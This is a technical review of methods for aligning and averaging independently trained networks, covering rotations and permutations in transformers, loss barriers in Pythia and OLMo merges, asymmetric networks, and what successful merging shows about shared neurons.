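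A general rotation would not have been an exact symmetry of these models. BERT normalises the residual stream after each layer adds its output, so the learned gains multiply the stream itself. Folding them into the next layer's weights would also change the values that bypass that layer.

Even after matching, the average correlation between paired features was at most 0.3, and using more sentences made no clear difference. Matching lowered the barrier between fine-tuned models on six of eight language-understanding tasks and raised it on the other two. On one paraphrase-recognition dataset, the barrier fell from 2.74 to 1.93.

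### Rotating the coordinates inside a head

Permutations are only a small part of the transformations that can be applied inside an attention head without changing its output. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* uses rotations instead, which have the advantage that a formula gives the one that best aligns two heads.

The same rotation R has to multiply a head's query and key matrices, so that their product stays the same. Matching model B's head to model A's therefore means minimising

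‖W_Q^A − R W_Q^B‖_F² + ‖W_K^A − R W_K^B‖_F²

This is a Procrustes problem with two terms, and its solution comes from the singular value decomposition of

S = W_Q^B (W_Q^A)ᵀ + W_K^B (W_K^A)ᵀ

If S has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best rotation is R = VUᵀ. The query and key biases add two more terms to S. A similar calculation aligns the value and output matrices. The method can also multiply the queries by a number and divide the keys by the same number, but the best number is usually close to 1.

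Matching takes only a few seconds and brings the weights of two vision transformers closer together than permutation methods do. (A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into patches and processes them like tokens.) Matching improves the averaged network's accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a plain average from 7.6% to 10.2%, which is about what random guessing achieves on ten classes. With a stronger merging method, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 32.5%.

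Results on language models were mixed. The models in each test were fine-tuned from one pretrained network on different datasets, so they already shared most of their axes. For RoBERTa, matching changed most scores by less than 0.1 points. The largest gain was for larger DeBERTa models trained to find names in text, where matching before averaging raised the score on an unfamiliar dataset from 10.8 to 23.3.

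The formula for S multiplies the weights of A and B over the coordinates of the residual stream, so it makes sense for independently trained models only if those coordinates mean the same thing in both. If the streams differ by a rotation, two heads that are identical apart from that rotation can look unrelated, so the streams have to be aligned before computing S.

### Aligning every part of the transformer

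Theus and colleagues start with the residual stream. They fold the normalisation's gains and mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights, align model B to model A in three steps, and then train the result.

#### One rotation for the stream

Every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream has one side indexed by the stream's coordinates. Stack these matrices for each model into a tall table, R_A or R_B, with one column per coordinate. The rotation Q is the solution of

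min over Q of ‖R_A − R_B Qᵀ‖_F²

which again takes one singular value decomposition. One rotation serves all layers, as the symmetry requires.

The rows of the two tables also have to correspond. In language models with the same vocabulary, the rows that hold token vectors already do. The rows for feed-forward neurons correspond only after the neurons are matched, which requires the rotation. The method therefore alternates between matching the neurons and estimating the rotation, using the latest estimate of each to improve the other.

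#### Heads

Because a head's separate matrices are partly arbitrary, the method compares heads by the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V, which are not. In the rotated stream, the products for a head of B become

Q W_QᵀW_K Qᵀ and Q W_O W_V Qᵀ

For each pair of heads, Theus and colleagues add the squared distance between their query-key products to the squared distance between their value-output products. They then use linear assignment to find the matching of heads with the smallest total distance.

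This matches each head with the right counterpart but doesn't align the coordinates inside it. Suppose two heads have one coordinate each, with query and key weights of 2 and 3 in one head and 6 and 1 in the other. Both products are 6, so the heads match perfectly. But averaging the weights gives 4 and 2, whose product is 8 rather than 6.

#### Feed-forward neurons

With Q fixed, each feed-forward layer becomes an ordinary assignment problem with the score table

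W_in^A Q (W_in^B)ᵀ + (W_out^A)ᵀ Q W_out^B

Each entry compares the incoming and outgoing weights of one neuron in A with those of one neuron in B, after Q rotates B's weights into A's axes. Without Q, two neurons that have the same function could score close to zero.

#### Training the alignment

These steps need no data. Theus and colleagues then refine the alignment by training it on the loss of the averaged network. They keep an unconstrained matrix for each permutation and for the rotation. In each training step, they

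- replace each matrix by the nearest permutation or rotation,
- apply these to model B,
- mix the two models, with between 40% and 60% of the weight on A, and
- compute the mixture's loss on training data and use its gradient to adjust the unconstrained matrices.

Model B computes the same function throughout, because only the symmetry transformations applied to it change. Optimizing the permutations requires the straight-through estimator described earlier, but the gradient passes directly through the step that finds the nearest rotation.

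The choice of mixing weights affects the result. Always using an even mixture gave low loss at the midpoint but higher loss on either side. Drawing the weight from the full range from 0 to 1 left a relatively high barrier near the midpoint.

### Rotation against permutation

The experiments used vision transformers with six layers and a 256-dimensional stream, and two small GPT-2-style language models with six layers and a 512-dimensional stream. The table also includes Verma and Elbayad's activation matching method and a version of the trained alignment restricted to permuting the stream.

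| Method | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, stream permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the language models, a barrier of 4.35 multiplies perplexity by about 77, a barrier of 1.58 by about 5, and a barrier of 0.41 by 1.5.

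The last two rows differ only in whether the residual stream is rotated or permuted. Rotation also did better without any training, so its advantage doesn't come only from training making use of its extra adjustable numbers. In a 256-dimensional stream, a rotation has 32,640 of these, many more than a permutation. When Theus and colleagues repeated the data-free steps on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell steadily with a rotated stream and levelled off after five rounds, while repeating them with a permuted stream brought no significant improvement. On CIFAR-10 and the language models, data-free matching with a rotation did about as well as trained matching with a permutation.

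These models were trained with Adam. If Adam fixed all the stream's axes and both models divided up their signals in the same way, a permutation with some sign changes would have been enough to align them. The ablation didn't allow sign changes, so it didn't fully test this possibility. But signs alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because the correlations between single coordinates in other models are weak.

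#### What training changed

Training left the permutations of heads and neurons essentially as weight matching had found them. It mainly changed the rotation.

To see by how much, Theus and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of the rotation from weight matching with those of the correction added by training. The angle of each eigenvalue shows how far the rotation turns some plane in the stream. For the rotation from weight matching, the angles were spread roughly evenly around the circle. This fits an arbitrary rotation, although a random reordering of many coordinates would look much the same. For the correction, the angles were concentrated near zero, mostly within 45°. The larger of these adjustments are substantial, although Theus and colleagues call them minor. A direction turned by 45° has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its old position.

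When it started from the data-free solution, the trained alignment removed the barrier on CIFAR-10 within one or two passes through the data. Without that starting point, some barrier remained after fifteen passes.

#### Different widths and softer matches

A stream can also be rotated into a larger space. If Q has 512 rows and 256 columns, and QᵀQ is the identity, Q maps a 256-dimensional stream into a 512-dimensional one while preserving all lengths and angles. With suitable scaling in the normalisation, the wider network computes the same function. Theus and colleagues used this to connect vision transformers with streams of these two sizes. The loss rose near the smaller model, but mixtures with more weight on the larger model showed no barrier.

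They also tried soft permutations, tables of nonnegative numbers in which each row and each column adds up to 1. These let one neuron correspond to a mixture of several. Soft permutations often improved the network at the midpoint, but the transformed model B no longer computed exactly its original function, because an elementwise nonlinearity doesn't commute with most such mixtures.

### Transforming both models

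Li and Shen applied these ideas to much larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of published models with the same architecture, including several sizes of Pythia. The two models in a pair often differed in training data as well as seed. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version with duplicates removed. The vision transformers also had different pretraining data.

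They made two main changes to the method. First, they trained the invertible maps inside each head (M for queries and keys, N for values) and a scale factor for the stream. They kept the permutations fixed because training didn't change any of them. Second, they transformed both models instead of only one.

Their rotations stay exact during training because they use the Cayley transform,

Q = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹

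where S is any matrix with Sᵀ = −S. In two dimensions, S has one free number t, and Q is a rotation by 2 arctan(t). Gradient descent can change t freely without ever leaving the set of rotations. For the maps inside heads, they multiply such a rotation by a matrix that stretches and shears.

| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | Pythia-14M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
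| Plain average | 6.57 | 6.47 | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.48 | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Theus and colleagues' trained matching | 2.00 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Li and Shen, one model transformed | 1.05 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Li and Shen, both transformed | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

#### Why two transformations help

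Transforming both models doesn't make any new averaged networks available. Take a matrix that writes to the stream, and let Q_A and Q_B be the two models' rotations. Then

(1 − α)Q_A W^A + αQ_B W^B = Q_A [(1 − α)W^A + α(Q_AᵀQ_B)W^B]

The part in square brackets is the result of leaving A unchanged and rotating B by Q_AᵀQ_B. The factor Q_A in front applies to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and its inverse applies to every matrix that reads from it, so the two cancel. Li and Shen prove the same for the other symmetries. They conclude that the gain comes from an easier optimisation problem, not from a larger set of possible alignments.

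Their ablations support this. The table gives the barrier when they leave out one part of the method.

| Version | ViT-Base | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| No maps for queries and keys | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| No maps for values | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 1.48 | 0.37 |
| One model transformed | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| One model transformed, different starting form | 1.47 | 0.41 |

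The last two versions start from the same averaged network. One applies the weight-matching solution to the model's weights and starts the trainable maps as identity matrices, while the other starts the trainable maps at the weight-matching solution. This difference alone changes the barrier for ViT-Base from 1.05 to 1.47, so the barrier left after training is only an upper limit on the lowest barrier the symmetries allow.

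The maps for queries and keys matter less in Pythia than in the vision transformer, possibly because Pythia uses rotary position encodings, which restrict these maps.

### Why weight matching fails on the larger models

Weight matching removed most of the barrier in the six-layer models of Theus and colleagues. It did almost nothing in Li and Shen's models, and for Pythia-410M it was worse than plain averaging, although Li and Shen's procedure also begins by rotating the residual stream.

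Li and Shen's explanation is that weight matching ignores the loss. It brings the weights as close together as possible, counting all differences equally whether or not they affect the output. Small misalignments can then add up from layer to layer. For example, if each averaged layer preserved 90% of the useful signal, six layers would preserve 53% of it and 24 layers would preserve 8%. The residual stream carries signals past the layers, so the real decline need not follow this pattern. Training the alignment can correct such errors because the loss depends on all the layers at once.

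The barrier is also a poor measure of partial progress when the averaged network is very bad. An image classifier that assigns equal probabilities to 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9. At the midpoint, the plain averages of the ViTs in this study classified about 0.1% of images correctly, the same rate as random guessing. Weight matching could improve the alignment considerably and still leave the averaged network no more accurate than that, but it does provide the starting point from which training succeeds.

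Pythia-14M has only six layers, yet weight matching still left a barrier of 8.17, so depth is not the whole explanation. Its two versions were trained on different data, for about 300 billion tokens, while the small GPT-2 models were trained on five passes through a collection of books. Either difference could make the weights harder to match, but no experiment has separated their effects from those of size and depth.

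### Perplexity between the endpoints

For language models, the barriers are easier to judge as perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the perplexities of the two original models and the midpoint between them, before and after Li and Shen's full alignment.

| Pair | Original models | Midpoint, unaligned | Midpoint, aligned | Barrier, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
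| Pythia-160M | 71.3 and 64.7 | 36,100 | 73.3 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 and 24.5 | 3,450 | 33.8 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.7 and 17.6 | 1,760 | 22.3 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 13.2 and 13.0 | 558 | 15.7 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 15.7 and 15.0 | 27,900 | 26.7 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.8 and 11.6 | 30,600 | 51.8 | 1.53 |

For Pythia-160M, perplexity peaks at 82.5, somewhat to one side of the midpoint. Among the vision models, ViT-Large never falls below 69.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.8% and 83.0% for the two original models.

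Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B are about the same size, and both have 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream. Yet the aligned midpoint is only about 20% worse than the original models for Pythia, and more than four times as bad for OLMo. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of training all play a part. Different data alone can't explain OLMo's high barrier, since the two Hugging Face models were trained on entirely different datasets and have a much lower one. The OLMo and Hugging Face pairs have the highest barriers in the table, and both use gated feed-forward layers, which Pythia lacks, but two pairs are too few to show that the gates are responsible.

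#### Below the endpoints

Aligned mixtures that consist mostly of one model do better than the original models. A mixture with 10% of one Pythia-6.9B model and 90% of the other has a perplexity of 9.7, well below 13.0. The unaligned mixtures show no such improvement.

The likely cause is that Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText's training articles. Adjusting a symmetry can't change an original model's outputs, but it can change a mixture's, so the mixtures adapted to WikiText's style while the originals could not. The barrier therefore compares adapted networks with unadapted ones. When measured from the lowest point on the path instead of the endpoints, the rise is 0.48 instead of 0.18 for Pythia-6.9B, and 0.60 for Pythia-160M.

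Merging also hurts performance more on other tasks. On a set of science questions, the Pythia-1B model merged with two-sided alignment scored 64.4%, compared with 83.9% for an original model and 35.5% for a plain average. On easy questions from a school science exam, it scored 37.2%, compared with 56.7% and 29.1%. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't mean the merged model keeps its other abilities, and suggest that training the alignment on more text might help.

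### Better results from permutations

Permutations can still do much better than weight matching suggests if they are chosen to keep the two networks from interfering with each other. Ito and colleagues reordered units this way and merged several image classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the original VGG-11 networks of standard width had a mean accuracy of 86.7%, and averaging their weights without alignment gave 60.9%. Weight matching raised this to 80.4%, and the new permutations raised it to about 87%. On MNIST, weight matching was still slightly better.

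The loss also stayed low throughout the triangle formed by the first network, the reordered second network and the sum of their weights. These losses include a correction that rescales the network's outputs, which averaging makes too small when the two computations run side by side. The correction doesn't affect accuracy.

Adding the weights of two wide ResNet-20s that had learned different halves of the CIFAR-10 classes gave an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 79.5% from averaging the two networks' outputs.

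None of this is evidence for preferring permutations to rotations in a transformer. Ito and colleagues tested only fully connected and convolutional networks, whose ReLU layers don't allow rotations, and left transformers to future work.

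## What successful merging shows about shared neurons

Averaging two networks can work even when alignment pairs units that have little in common, or when no units are paired. A successful average therefore does not show that the networks' units correspond.

### What weight matching aligns

Weight matching searches for the order of B's units that brings its weights closest to A's. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) measured how much this reduces the distance between them. The table gives the paper's averages over five merges. The barriers are for the midpoint only, so they can be negative.

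| Network | Dataset | Barrier | Barrier predicted from curvature | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.96 | 6.6% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 7.52 | 7.0% |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (photographs of clothing) | −0.18 | 0.93 | 17.9% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | −0.03 | 0.04 | 20.3% |

A 7% reduction is very small. If the two weight vectors have the same norm and were unrelated before matching, their cosine similarity afterwards is 1 − 0.93², or about 0.14.

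The predicted barrier comes from a second-order approximation. If the loss is roughly quadratic between two minima a distance β apart, the barrier at the midpoint is β²/8 times the average curvature along the line. Except on MNIST, this prediction is far too high, so the networks are too far apart for the approximation to hold, and closeness can't explain why their average works.

Ito and colleagues found a better explanation by splitting each weight matrix into its singular components:

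W = Σ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term measures the input along the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value sᵢ, and writes it along the direction uᵢ. Reordering units rearranges the entries of the u and v vectors but can't change the singular values. These hardly differ between networks anyway: in ten networks trained from different seeds, the singular values of the hidden layers were nearly identical. Weight matching then amounts to maximising, summed over all layers,

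Σᵢⱼ sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · P uⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P′ vⱼᴮ)

where P reorders the layer's own units and P′ those of the layer before. Because of the factor sᵢᴬ sⱼᴮ, aligning two components with singular values of 10 counts 100 times as much as aligning two with singular values of 1.

Suppose a layer in networks A and B has one singular value of 4 and 99 singular values of 1, and matching aligns only the strongest component. The distance between the two weight matrices then falls by only 7%. But a unit input along v₁ produces 4u₁ in network A, in network B and in their average. If nearly all inputs point along v₁, the average gives nearly the same outputs as the originals, even though 99 of the 100 components are unrelated. Ito and colleagues found that the inputs to hidden layers lie mostly along the directions with large singular values.

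They also measured alignment by computing the same sum without the singular values and dividing it by the number of components, so that a perfect match scores 1. Before matching, the score was close to 0. After matching, it was higher for the strong components than for all components together, but it reached only about 0.2 in VGG-11 and ResNet-20, even for components whose singular values were at least 30% of the largest.

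Two networks can be aligned along a few directions without their individual units matching closely, because each direction is spread over many units. If only one direction mattered, one could pair the units by sorting the entries of each network's vector for that direction by size. In a layer of 512 units, this would align the two vectors almost perfectly even if their entries were independent random draws from the same distribution. Paired units would contribute similar amounts to that direction but could otherwise respond to different things. Real layers have several strong directions, and the permutation has to suit the next layer too, so the pairing is less arbitrary. Still, this effect helps explain why averaging networks can work when matched units have a correlation of only about 0.4, as Jordan and colleagues found.

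#### Permutations trained on the loss

The evidence for matching units is weaker still when the permutation is trained on the loss of the averaged network. Ito and colleagues reached barriers of 0.06 for VGG-11 and 0.12 for ResNet-20 this way. But the distance between the weights didn't fall at all, and the alignment scores for the strong components were 0.04 and 0.01, so the paired units were no more alike in their weights than units that happen to have the same index.

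Ito and colleagues used three networks to compare weight matching with permutations trained on the loss. They matched B and C separately to A, then averaged the reordered B with the reordered C. The barrier between B and C was lower with weight matching. If weight matching lines up both B and C with A's strongest directions, they should also be roughly lined up with each other. This isn't guaranteed when each permutation is fitted to the shape of the loss between one particular pair.

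### Averages without any matching

The permutation conjecture applies to wide networks, and a common explanation is that wider networks have more permutations to choose from. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, tested this by averaging very wide networks with their units in the original order. They used 16 times the standard width for fully connected networks and VGG-11, and 32 times for ResNet-20. As width increased, the averaged network's accuracy rose steadily until it was close to that of the original networks.

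| Network | Dataset | Accuracy lost, no matching | Accuracy lost, weight matching | Loss barrier, no matching | Loss barrier, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.5 points | 0.0 points | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 0.09 | 0.17 |

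In three of the four rows, weight matching made the average worse, although the results varied a lot between merges. Randomly reordering the units first also left the accuracy high, so their order hardly matters at these widths.

#### Two networks in one

In very wide networks, A's weights produce almost no signal from B's activations, and B's weights produce almost none from A's, even though nobody has arranged the units to avoid interference. The averaged network therefore performs both computations at once, as long as the ReLU of a sum is close to the sum of the ReLUs. Averaging halves the signal at every layer, so the activations after ℓ layers are the sum of the two networks' activations divided by 2^ℓ. Apart from their size, the final scores are those of an ensemble that adds the outputs of A and B.

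This shrinkage raises the loss without affecting accuracy, so Ito and colleagues corrected for it before measuring the loss barriers in the table. They multiplied the final scores by a constant chosen on 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the other 80%. Without this correction, a loss barrier remained even where the accuracy had recovered.

The ReLU condition holds because most units in these wide networks hardly respond to anything, and the two networks' active units are mostly in different positions. Suppose A uses only units 1 and 2 of a layer, and B uses only units 3 and 4. The ReLU then acts on each network's signals separately, and the average contains both sets of signals. Width alone would bring the two sides of the approximation fairly close, with a cosine similarity of about 0.93 for random Gaussian inputs, but the trained networks came closer.

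These merges succeed because units with the same index don't correspond. The averaged network stores the two original networks in different units. It would do this whether or not they had learned the same features, so its success is not evidence for neuron-level universality.

The result depends on how the networks were trained. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, tends to leave many units idle in wide networks. Ito and colleagues set it to 0.003 in most experiments, but at 0.0001, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again. Ito and colleagues also tested only small image datasets, and their study doesn't explain successful merges at ordinary widths. But in very wide networks, a low barrier after matching means little until someone has tried the same merge with the units in random order.

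### Networks whose units cannot be reordered

If arbitrary unit order is what separates independently trained networks, networks with a fixed order should average well without any alignment. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built two kinds of network to test this:

- In **W-asymmetric** networks, some of each unit's incoming weights are random constants that training can't change. Each unit has a different pattern of constant positions, so swapping two units would require trainable weights where the design has constants.
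- In **σ-asymmetric** networks, the usual nonlinearity gives way to σ(x) = sigmoid(Fx) ⊙ x, where F is a fixed random matrix. Each unit's output then depends on a different mixture of all the units, which rules out reordering.

Both networks in a pair share the same constants, so unit 5 in one network has something in common with unit 5 in the other before training. The table shows the loss barrier at the midpoint. Only the networks in the Git Re-Basin column were aligned before averaging.

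| Network and dataset | Standard | Standard, Git Re-Basin | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | About 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, links between research papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The W-asymmetric results are strong evidence that unit order causes much of the barrier in ordinary networks. W-asymmetric networks had lower barriers than standard networks aligned with Git Re-Basin on every task except MNIST, where both barriers were close to zero. Lim and colleagues suggest that Git Re-Basin may have missed the best permutations, that other symmetries may matter, or that W-asymmetric networks may have another helpful property. Trained asymmetric networks were often about as far apart as standard ones, so closeness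 doesn't explain their lower barriers, just as it didn't explain the success of weight matching.

The σ-asymmetric networks are harder to explain. Lim and colleagues prove that their nonlinearity has no permutation symmetry, yet most of the barrier remains, so formally removing a symmetry is evidently not enough.

#### When a neuron has a fixed role

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. They set the constants in W-asymmetric networks to zero, which still rules out exact reordering. The barrier between unaligned fully connected networks stayed high, and matching the units lowered it about as well as in standard networks. Only large constants made the networks easy to average without alignment. Lim and colleagues had also found that the constants needed to be large, for example with a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the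 trained weights.

Two neurons only have to be interchangeable on the inputs that occur. A neuron with no connection to one pixel can usually get the same information from neighbouring pixels, so it can take over another neuron's role, although it may need larger weights.

Bürgin and colleagues measure this cost by the size of the trainable weights. In the simplest case, neuron i has fixed weights fᵢ, and training adds to them to reach total weights aᵢ. The cost is ‖aᵢ − fᵢ‖². If neurons i and j swap roles, their combined cost changes by

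‖aⱼ − fᵢ‖² + ‖aᵢ − fⱼ‖² − ‖aᵢ − fᵢ‖² − ‖aⱼ − fⱼ‖² = 2(aᵢ − aⱼ) · (fᵢ − fⱼ)

Without fixed weights, swapping two neurons doesn't change the squared norm of the trained weights. If the fixed weights are much larger than what training adds, neuron i's total weights aᵢ are close to its fixed weights fᵢ, and swapping neurons i and j increases that squared norm by about 2‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖². Training tends to keep the weights it adds small, so when the fixed weights are this large, each feature usually ends up in the same neuron in every run.

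The fixed weights add to this penalty only along directions in which the inputs vary. If the inputs vary in k dimensions and the layer has m neurons, the smallest gap between the fixed parts of any two neurons scales as √k · m^(−2/k). With 64 neurons, that is about 0.02 for k = 2 and 4.4 for k = 32. When the inputs vary in few dimensions, many pairs of neurons can therefore swap roles with little penalty.

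Bürgin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data, using 64-neuron networks with large fixed weights. At the midpoint between two networks, training accuracy dropped by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 points for k = 8 and 6.1 points for k = 32. Each figure is an average over only two pairs of networks, but the drop clearly shrinks as k increases.

Missing connections can also fix neurons' roles without any constants, if a neuron that lacks a connection to one input can't get the same signal from another. In another artificial task, two signals each appeared in up to ten of 20 input positions, and each weight had a 15% chance of being trainable. When a signal appeared in only one position, most neurons couldn't read it, and averaging the networks worked well without alignment. With ten copies, about 80% of neurons could read any given signal, and the barrier between the networks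 was high.

In these networks, a low barrier did coincide with matching units. Bürgin and colleagues measured the correlation between units with the same index and between units paired by the best one-to-one assignment. As the fixed weights grew, these correlations became almost equal on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while random pairings had much lower correlations.

However, that agreement is partly built in, because the shared constants push both networks towards the same units. Bürgin and colleagues also argue that large constants limit what a network can learn, because a two-layer network whose weights change only slightly during training stays close to its initial random features and can't represent some functions well. Fixing the units' roles makes asymmetric networks easier to average, but this doesn't show that networks without fixed roles would learn the same units.

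### How much a trained alignment can fit

When researchers train the alignment itself, the averaged network may work partly because the training fitted it to the task. Transformers give such training a lot to adjust. Pythia-160M has a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 layers of 12 heads, each with 64 coordinates. The rotation of the stream has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters. Each head has one 64 × 64 matrix for its queries and keys and another for its values, which adds up to

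12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

parameters before rotary position encodings restrict the first kind. Together, that is close to 1% of the number of weights in the model. Transforming both models doubles the count, though it makes no additional averages possible.

The best defence of these results is that every transformation leaves both original networks' functions unchanged. Training the alignment therefore only selects which of many equivalent versions of each network to average, whereas fine-tuning 1.5 million weights could change what the networks compute.

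That choice can still change the average a great deal. Take the two one-coordinate heads from the previous section, with query and key weights of 2 and 3 in one and 6 and 1 in the other. Multiplying the second head's query weight by m and dividing its key weight by m keeps its product at 6. The averaged head has the product

½(2 + 6m) · ½(3 + 1/m) = 3 + (9m + 1/m)/2

This is 8 for m = 1, 6 for m = 1/3 and 0 for m = −1/3. Other choices of m can give any value above 6 or below 0. Training could use this freedom to make the midpoint good at a task, whether or not that brings the two heads into agreement. Some fitting of this kind does happen, because some aligned Pythia mixtures predict WikiText better than either original model.

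The number of parameters probably isn't the main reason for the low barriers, though. When Li and Shen allowed only rotations inside the heads, which roughly halves the free parameters there, the barrier for ViT-Base rose only from 0.82 to 0.88. Letting the matrices take any values raised it to 0.97. If the low barrier came mostly from fitting, the extra freedom should have helped more, unless it also made training harder.

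#### Unrelated networks as a control

A more direct check would be to train the same alignment between two networks that have learned unrelated things. If the barrier fell almost as far, a low barrier would be little evidence of what two networks share. Li and Shen's main comparisons don't include such a pair. They compare their method with weaker alignments of the same models, which shows that it finds better alignments but not how far fitting alone could lower the barrier.

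Something close to this control exists for permutations. The successful merger of a digit classifier with a clothing classifier can't have depended on the two networks having the same units throughout.

Model stitching, a related method, has the same problem. It connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained layer, and treats the networks as compatible if the combination performs well. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the layer sending the signal was much deeper in its network than the layer receiving it. They suspect that the connecting layer doesn't reproduce the representation the receiving layer normally receives, but produces a different one that gives similar results.

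*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites another such case, in which networks trained to rely on different visual cues can be stitched together, and likewise says it is misleading to call them highly similar. An untrained network at least provides a baseline for such tests. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports how well the stitched network performs when its first layers are random.

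### When the barrier stays high

A high barrier does not prove that two networks differ, because a better search for an alignment may remove it. For one pair of small vision transformers, Li and Shen report a barrier of 6.58 both for the plain average and after weight matching. An existing method for training the alignment lowered it to 2.18, and their own method lowered it to 1.11. The networks stayed the same, so the higher barriers were at least partly due to the limits of the search. Nobody knows how much of the remaining 1.11 is also due to those limits.

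Even the right permutation can leave a high loss barrier if averaging the weights reduces the variance of the activations, as it did in the ImageNet networks that REPAIR improved. Comparisons between architectures are also risky, because some have fewer symmetries for alignment to use. Li and Shen acknowledge that this can limit their method, and that the known symmetries may not account for every misalignment between two models.

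Ainsworth and colleagues tested a search on a network and a reordered copy of it, which shows only that the search works in the easiest case. A harder test would alter the copy until its units matched the original's no better than the units of two independently trained networks match each other, then check whether the search still found the known order. If it did, a high barrier between independently trained networks would be more convincing evidence that the networks differ.

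Comparing activations directly avoids much of this uncertainty. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron with every neuron in the other models, so when they found no good counterpart for most GPT-2 neurons, they can't have overlooked one.
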